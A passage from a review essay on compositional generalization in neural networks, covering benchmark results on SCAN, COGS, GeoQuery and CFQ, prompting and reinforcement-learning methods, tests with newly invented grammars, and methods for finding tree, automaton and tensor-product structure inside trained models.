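On GeoQuery, the grammar's answers were right 86% to 96% of the time, but on the two hardest splits it produced no answer for more than half of the questions. On Spider it covered almost no questions, so NQG-T5 was in effect plain T5.

The grammars fail to cover some inputs partly because a rule applies only to the exact words it contains. The GeoQuery grammar had a rule that "towns" means cities, but it would need another rule for every other synonym because it can't represent that two words are similar in meaning. SQL is also difficult to cover because one part of a question can affect several separate parts of the query. Most of the rules induced for Spider only substituted table and column names.

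On longer GeoQuery queries, NQG-T5 scored 14.8 points more than the grammar alone, all from T5's answers to the 56.7% of questions that the grammar didn't cover. T5 got only about a quarter of those questions right. On the questions that the grammar did cover, T5 alone would have scored about 56%, against the grammar's 86%. The grammar clearly improved on T5 where it applied, but it couldn't help with the questions that were hardest for T5. Qiu and colleagues later made some progress on such questions by using a grammar to generate training data for T5.

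Accuracy on SCAN was a poor predictor of accuracy on GeoQuery. A network called CGPS, which other researchers had designed with SCAN in mind, beat T5 on SCAN's length split by 20.3% to 14.4%, but scored 9.3% on the longer GeoQuery queries, where T5 scored 39.1%. Using a larger T5, with 3 billion parameters, raised accuracy on Spider's very different combinations from 60.9% to 69.6% but lowered it on SCAN's length split to 3.3%.

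### Is a prompt a grammar in words?

By 2022, some pretrained models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this on SCAN's length split with code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained on code. They gave the model 14 commands with worked translations, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. In their own method, least-to-most prompting, the model also saw eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. It then translated the shorter commands one at a time, with its earlier answers in view:

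```
command     look around right thrice and walk

look right                 →  TURN_RIGHT + LOOK
look around right          →  (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4
look around right thrice   →  (TURN_RIGHT + LOOK) * 4 * 3
walk                       →  WALK
```

Least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%, no better than a prompt whose examples gave only the answers. Both methods used the same 14 translations, so the difference came from breaking the commands into parts.

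Together, the two sets of examples contain most of the information in a SCAN grammar. Zhou and colleagues chose the translations to "fully cover the semantics" of the commands, and the decompositions show which words form a phrase. One of them shows that "thrice" applies to the whole of "look around right". The standard training set for the length split contains no such command, so the 99.7% isn't comparable with the scores of networks trained on that set.

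The prompt still isn't a grammar in the strict sense, because nothing forces the model to apply the examples correctly. In seven of its 13 errors, the model treated "after" as "and". In another, it had to write an action four times and repeat that three times, but it wrote the action nine times instead of twelve. Least-to-most prompting was also less reliable on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. Accuracy fell from 94% with four words to 74% with twelve, mostly because the model dropped or added letters.

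Ordinary sentences are harder to break down than SCAN commands, so in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted the same model to parse each sentence in steps, finding its clauses, then its noun phrases, then its verb phrases. A hand-designed procedure used the resulting parse tree to pick relevant training examples and to make a series of simpler questions, which the model answered before the original one. For the nested clauses of COGS, the researchers repeated a single prompt that extracted the outermost clause until no clauses were left.

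This method scored 99.2% on COGS, with simplified logical forms, and 95.0% on CFQ, where LeAR had scored 90.9%. The trees provide symbolic structure, even though a language model builds them. However, the method is looser than a synchronous grammar. In CFQ, the translation of a phrase such as "art director" depends on the rest of the question, so Drozdov and colleagues had the model translate whole questions of increasing complexity rather than isolated phrases.

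The scaffolding also accounts for only part of the high CFQ score. On 500 questions from one of the three CFQ splits, the full method scored 94.4%, chain-of-thought prompting 87.2%, and a prompt with only examples and answers 80.8%. The two simpler methods took a vote among 16 sampled answers. A fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters had scored 65.0% on that split. Even without decomposition, a stronger pretrained model thus did much better than T5, and adding decomposition removed most of the remaining errors.

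### Rewarding whole answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each word of the correct output in turn. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, asked whether it works better to judge complete answers. After some supervised training, their models wrote eight answers to each input, and training made the better ones more likely. One version rewarded only exact matches. The other gave partial credit for using the right elements, such as JUMP, and for arranging them in the right pattern, whatever the elements were. These are the accuracies in percent:

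| Model and training | SCAN, longer outputs | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | GeoQuery, new patterns | GeoQuery, longer queries | CFQ, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama, exact-match reward | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 45.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama, partial credit | 23.4 | 70.7 | 82.9 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen, supervised | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 28.2 | 78.7 |
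| Qwen, exact-match reward | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 75.3 | 32.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, partial credit | 21.8 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 77.9 | 33.8 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but usually by only a few points. The largest gain was on SCAN's longer outputs, where even the best score was far below the 100% that NeSS and NQG reached. The COGS scores are little evidence about structural generalization, since a model can reach them by succeeding only on the lexical categories.

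Fu and Liu also gave the Llama models ten attempts at each longer SCAN command. At least one attempt was correct for 23.8% of commands after either supervised training or reinforcement learning with the exact-match reward, and for 24.4% with partial credit. The result was similar on the hardest CFQ split. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce, without teaching them a rule that covered many more commands. The models were from 2024 and had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the effect might be different for much larger ones.

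### Following a newly invented grammar

Nobody appears to have published COGS or SLOG scores for the strongest models of late 2026, and results for T5, LLaMA and other older models don't show how these newer ones would score. The closest recent evidence comes from tests that put a newly invented grammar in the prompt. These tests measure whether a model can follow rules it has just read, not whether it can infer rules from examples.

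*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a randomly generated grammar could produce a given string. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models tested in spring 2025, was right 70.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the largest grammars, with almost 500 rules for combining phrases, every model was close to chance. The models often identified a correct method, and on small grammars some wrote out a correct derivation. But a correct search needs more steps as strings get longer, and beyond a certain length the models wrote less. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they found that models had switched from derivations to guesses based on features such as the string's length, so part of the failure came from abandoning a method that worked.

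*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, April 2026) tested models on translation between pairs of invented languages. The prompt contained the whole synchronous grammar, including the vocabulary, but no example translations. The source language put the verb before the object, as English does, and the target language put it after. The table compares the share of translations that were exactly right with the share that had all the right words in any order.

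| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact | GPT-5, right words | GPT-5 nano, exact | GPT-5 nano, right words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 4.6% | 80.4% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 95.4% | 0.8% | 14.6% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 84.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 55.8% | 0% | 0% |

With the smallest grammar, GPT-5 nano usually produced the right words in the wrong order. GPT-5 had little trouble with word order at any grammar size. Even with 8,037 rules, errors in word order alone accounted for only 7 of the 51 points it lost, and its most common errors were wrong, missing or untranslated words. This is almost the reverse of COGS, where standard networks got the words right but failed on the structure. The GPT-5 result is good evidence that a network with no built-in parser can apply a small synchronous grammar it has never seen.

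GPT-5's accuracy still depended on things that wouldn't affect a parser. It fell from 95% on sentences of about five words to 73% on the longest ones, and to 0% when the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, although the rules were no harder. The researchers suggest that the model has trouble writing unfamiliar sequences of characters.

They also compare their results with earlier work on Kalamang, an Indonesian language with very little written text. Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that models with a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt benefited mainly from its example translations and much less from its explanations of the grammar. GPT-5's success without examples shows that a grammar alone can be enough in a simple invented language, whose rules have none of the ambiguity of a real one.

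Deep nesting produced much lower scores. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) invented small programming languages for moving a robot. They replaced the keywords with random strings such as "v_xkqm" and had models translate instructions nested up to ten levels deep. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote programs that followed the grammar in 68.5% of cases, had the right effect in 60.0%, and matched the structure of the instructions in 39.5%. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 38.0%, 16.0% and 10.0%.

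GPT-5 mini's programs had the right effect in 60.5% of cases but the right structure in only 6.0%. The structure score was strict. Models sometimes calculated an expression such as 3 + 4 instead of copying it into the program, which counts as an error even though the robot does the same thing. The smaller GPT-5 mini also did far better than GPT-5.2 on effect, so the scores probably reflect more than general ability.

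The researchers conclude that models depend on familiar keywords, but their evidence is weak. In the one model they tested both with and without ordinary keywords, restoring the keywords raised the structure score only from 9.0% to 10.5%, or three more correct programs out of 200. Nesting depth had a much clearer effect, lowering the same model's structure score from 39% at two levels to 0.5% at twenty.

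None of the models in these three studies is among the strongest at the end of 2026. The studies show which features of a grammar were difficult for models from 2025, but not how difficult those features still are for newer models.

### What the model may have seen before

Pretrained models have probably read many sentences built like those in COGS, and may even have read the test itself. Drozdov and colleagues argue that memorized answers can't explain their method's scores, because plain prompting did worse and their method also required answers to intermediate questions the model had never seen. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that seeing similar structures in pretraining helped the model.

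An invented vocabulary ensures that the answers are new, but the model may still have seen the same word order in real languages and the same parsing methods in textbooks. In *RELIC*, Petty and colleagues acknowledge that a model may succeed by applying a known method to a new grammar, so success would not show that it could discover the method.

A sequence of operations that never occurred in training may compute the same function as one that did. Pruthi and colleagues found that such equivalences helped small Transformers, and they found the same effect when they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy on new combinations improved significantly when the fine-tuning data included different programs that did the same thing. When a model's pretraining data is unknown, nobody can check how many such equivalents it contained.

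This matters far more to a claim that a network can extend a structure to a position where it has never occurred than to a claim that a network can become systematic without a built-in grammar. Broad exposure to text is a legitimate way for a network to become systematic in the second sense, much like the varied training sets of Moisio and colleagues on a larger scale.

### Models that write their own programs

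Many current models can also write and run code. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), for example, measures how well models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 use external software tools. SCAN needs only about 20 grammar rules, so a model with access to Python could write a short interpreter and run every test command through it. If the rules were right, the length of the output would hardly matter. Similarly, a standard parser could handle the grammars in *RELIC*, where the models could only guess on the largest examples.

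The least-to-most experiment already included a small version of this. The model wrote expressions such as `"LOOK" * 2`, and an ordinary script expanded them into actions. The script wasn't essential, because in a separate test the model expanded such expressions itself with 99.7% accuracy. But the notation removed part of what makes the length split hard, which is having to write dozens of actions in a row.

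A program of this kind is symbolic scaffolding, but nobody built its rules into the network or designed the network to induce a grammar. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, by contrast, uses a network designed to do so. The network has to generalize to infer the rules from examples, and the interpreter then applies them without error. A high score by a model that can run code is therefore evidence that it found the right rules, but not that it could apply them reliably by itself.

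People also add automata to language models from outside. In grammar-constrained decoding, described by Li and colleagues, software such as XGrammar uses an automaton with a stack to block any next symbol that would break a given grammar. This can ensure that the output is well formed, but not that its meaning is correct. In Li and colleagues' robot test, more than 40% of the DeepSeek-V3.2 programs that followed the grammar still had the wrong structure.

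## Whether trained networks come to contain a grammar

A network with no built-in grammar might still learn one in training. If it does, its success would show that the grammar doesn't have to be built in, but not that a network can generalize systematically without one. The two sides would then disagree only about where the grammar comes from.

### What would count as finding one

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns representations with constituents and processes that respond to them, so testing it requires evidence from inside the network. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that most tests since then have measured only behavior. In their view, a network that behaved systematically on a well-designed test without systematic representations would refute the argument. If the network had such representations,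 defenders of the Classical view could say that it merely implements a Classical system.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) proposes using a set of behavioral measures, rather than the network's internals, to decide whether a learner is compositional. Griffiths and colleagues want to examine the internals, but they note that researchers still need a theory of when one kind of system implements another.

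That question matters because the match may be inexact. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) defends limitivism, Smolensky's term for the view that networks approximate symbol systems without ever quite implementing them. A close but imperfect match would support limitivism rather than strict implementation, which requires an exact match.

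A set of trees would not be enough either. The grammar-level evidence that Willkomm and colleagues describe would also have to include the grammar's categories and rules.

### Tree-likeness

In a network that combines words along a tree, the vector for "red apples" depends only on "red" and "apples", whereas in a Transformer it could vary from sentence to sentence. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) based a measurement on this difference in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*.

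They first compute a phrase's vector in its sentence. Then they block the phrase's words from drawing on anything outside the phrase and compute the vector again. If the two vectors are close, the network treats the phrase as a unit. To find a tree for the whole sentence, a program repeatedly makes the split whose two halves have the smallest total distance. Here is the first split for one sentence, with made-up distances:

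```
red | apples are delicious      0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55
red apples | are delicious      0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15     chosen
red apples are | delicious      0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55
```

The tree score of a network is the average over sentences S of

E_T[d(S, T)] − d(S, T*),

where d(S, T) is the total distance for the phrases in tree T, T* is the chosen tree, and E_T averages over random trees. The comparison with random trees is necessary because a network that ignored context altogether would have a distance of zero for every phrase in every tree.

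Murty and colleagues trained eight Transformers on COGS, GeoQuery and a modified version of PCFG, and seven became more tree-like during training. In six of the eight, adding noise to one word changed another word's vector more when the two shared a phrase in the tree chosen for their sentence than when they were the same distance apart but in different phrases.

To see whether tree-likeness predicts generalization, they saved copies of four-layer networks throughout training on COGS and GeoQuery. The tree score tracked accuracy on new combinations more closely than accuracy on familiar kinds of input did. On COGS, however, familiar accuracy is easy to beat as a predictor. It levels off long before accuracy on new combinations does, as Csordás and colleagues found, so almost anything that keeps rising through training would predict better. Most COGS categories also test lexical generalization,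 so the correlation may have little to do with new structures.

The trees themselves are less impressive than the tree scores. These figures show how well they matched the correct trees, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Trees | COGS | PCFG, modified | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen by the method | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| always split off the first word | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

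A fixed rule that ignores the network did as well as Murty and colleagues' method on COGS and much better on the other two datasets, even though they had tuned one setting of the method to match the correct trees. The Transformers came to treat some stretches of a sentence as units, but these were often not the phrases of the grammar.

### Reading a transducer out of a network

A tree shows which words belong together but not what the network does with them. An extracted automaton is more explicit, because anyone can read off its states and transitions. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks in the early 1990s, using small artificial languages. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, applied the idea to real data. In their main task, the input is a dictionary form with grammatical tags, such as "run" with tags for the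 third person singular present, and the output is the inflected word "runs". The procedure has five steps:

1. Align the letters of each input and output. For "run" and "runs", the input letter "n" could go with "ns".
2. Train a small recurrent network to predict each piece of output from its current state vector and the next input symbol.
3. Record the state vectors for the training words, and for new combinations of words and tags that the network inflects itself.
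4. Sort the vectors into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the transducer, and the network's moves between clusters become transitions.
5. Split any cluster in which the same symbol often leads to different outputs or different next states. Then remove redundant states.

Ginn and colleagues compared the results with transducers that linguistics students had built by hand, in about 40 hours each, and with OSTIA, a standard algorithm for learning transducers. OSTIA starts with a machine that lists the training examples, then merges its states wherever doing so doesn't contradict an example. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out words.

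| Language | Extracted from network | OSTIA | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewa | 99.3 | 61.8 | 100 |
| Cebuano | 86.5 | 13.5 | 86.5 |
| Swahili | 52.6 | 56.9 | 100 |
| Tagalog | 38.3 | 1.9 | 77.8 |
| average of 22 languages | 76 | 16 | 90 |

OSTIA also produces a transducer, so the symbolic format can't explain the 60-point difference. The network's state vectors were a much better guide than OSTIA's merging rule to which cases to treat alike. Better alignment of the letters may also have helped.

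These scores don't show how faithfully the transducer copies the network, because Ginn and colleagues don't report the network's own accuracy on the held-out words. They also trained the network with a penalty that pushes it towards automaton-like behavior, so it isn't a fair sample of what networks learn without one. And the extracted machine for Cebuano has 280 states, while the hand-built one does equally well with 30. This inflection task has a finite number of possible inputs, and an automaton can reproduce any network on a finite set of inputs by listing the answers. Finding such an automaton is therefore weak evidence that the network contains a grammar, unless the automaton is compact or also works on new inputs.

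Direct comparisons between trained networks and automata come from toy languages. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports 100% agreement between networks and the automata extracted from them on a standard set of small test languages. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network that learned parity. After training, many different strings produced state vectors that were no longer distinguishable, and merging these vectors gave a finite automaton with the same outputs. If the merged vectors are exactly equal, the network and automaton must agree on strings of any length, since the network can never reach a state that the automaton lacks. If the vectors are only close, small differences can grow, so agreement on the tested strings does not guarantee agreement on longer ones.

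*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) shows how to prove that an automaton extracted from a network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. The proof doesn't cover the network, which may still give a different answer for some of those inputs.

### Computing the whole from its parts

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, applied Montague's definition of compositionality, on which LeAR relies, to a network's vectors. If Φ(e) is the vector for an expression e, there should be an operation ⋆ for which Φ(jump twice) is close to Φ(jump) ⋆ Φ(twice). They train a small function to serve as ⋆, and call its average remaining error

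HE = E[ ‖Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) − Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)‖² ]

the homomorphism error, where e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations.

An and Du trained small Transformers on SCAN-like commands with at most two verbs, then tested them on commands with five to twelve. They also inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. As they added more of these words, accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for "twice" and "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve relating accuracy to this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

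An and Du then added the error to the training objective as a penalty, so that networks learned to keep it low. These networks had lower errors and significantly higher accuracy (p = 0.023) than networks with the same random seeds and noise but no penalty.

The penalty tests composition less directly than it appears to. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors at "jump" and "twice". The small function ⋆ receives both vectors and only has to average them, so a perfect ⋆ exists for every network, including one that has memorized its commands. The error also falls if all the vectors shrink. The penalty improved accuracy, but better composition may not be the reason, and An and Du did not compare the penalty with a different one.

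A more demanding approach is to fit a model that explicitly composes its vectors and measure how well they approximate the network's vectors. Andreas (2019) introduced this approach in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) used Smolensky's tensor products to apply it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN. They also changed the network's outputs in predictable ways by editing its vectors. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to large language models.

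Their formula builds a tensor product from words and roles, then applies one linear transformation. They fitted it to the vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, then replaced the model's own vectors for the input with the formula's. On six tasks, including arithmetic, short Python programs and turning statements into questions, accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the model's normal score. They could also move a word by changing its role:

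```
input     The economists stopped the polite tourists
edit      subtract "polite" as object adjective
          add "polite" as subject adjective
result    the model answers as if it had read
          The polite economists stopped the tourists
```

Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In a separate check, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula without certain word-role pairs. Except in arithmetic, the formula still predicted the vectors for those pairs much better than it could have if the model stored every pair separately.

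This is the strongest evidence so far that an ordinary network acquires constituents and uses them. It supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network contains constituents, and their opponents' view that nobody has to build them in. But McCoy and colleagues assigned the roles with parsing procedures they wrote for each task, so they didn't recover a grammar from the model. Although the model's vectors agree with those parses, the experiment doesn't show what rules, if any, the model followed to reach them. And in seven language models, the vector for the period at the end of a complex sentence encoded the words mainly by their position in the sentence rather than by syntax.

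McCoy and colleagues take the imperfect match as support for limitivism. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors for the final period, and it got 71% exactly right. The same decoder got 96% right when given the formula's vectors instead, as if the formula had removed noise from a structure already there.

### Structure without systematic behavior, and the reverse

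If networks represent words and roles separately, it is puzzling that they fail on COGS when "hedgehog" moves from subject to object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form orderly vectors only for combinations it has met. They compare the network to word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word. Its vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to its vector for "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table, so if "queen" had been missing from the training data, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. Their own test with missing pairs doesn't rule out this explanation for GPT-OSS, because they withheld the pairs from the formula and not from the model's training.

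A network can also contain useful structure without using it. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a Transformer learned a task governed by a few hidden variables. The researchers could read those variables from the Transformer's internal vectors, but it failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only after they added a second network that received the variables explicitly.

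More than one mechanism can produce good behavior. Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it predicted the next turn extremely well. But the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and it produced far fewer valid routes when the researchers forced it to take detours. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) argues that networks can even handle new combinations on a particular task without a compositional strategy.

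Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, found one property of representations that does help predict which combinations will fail. In the earlier tensor product example, the vectors for subject and object were at right angles, so multiplying the grid by the subject vector returned exactly John. If the object vector were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the two roles would point in nearly the same direction:

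```
subject · object  =  0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6  =  0.96
reading out the subject  =  John + 0.96 × the girl  =  (3.88, 2.96)
```

The result matches neither the vector for John, (1, 2), nor the vector for the girl, (3, 1). A more careful calculation could still separate the two, but Lu and colleagues argue that noise makes such a calculation unreliable in a real network. In small Transformers trained on SCAN, accuracy was lowest on commands whose words had the most similar vectors. The same pattern held in large language models for two-step questions and for facts requested in different languages.
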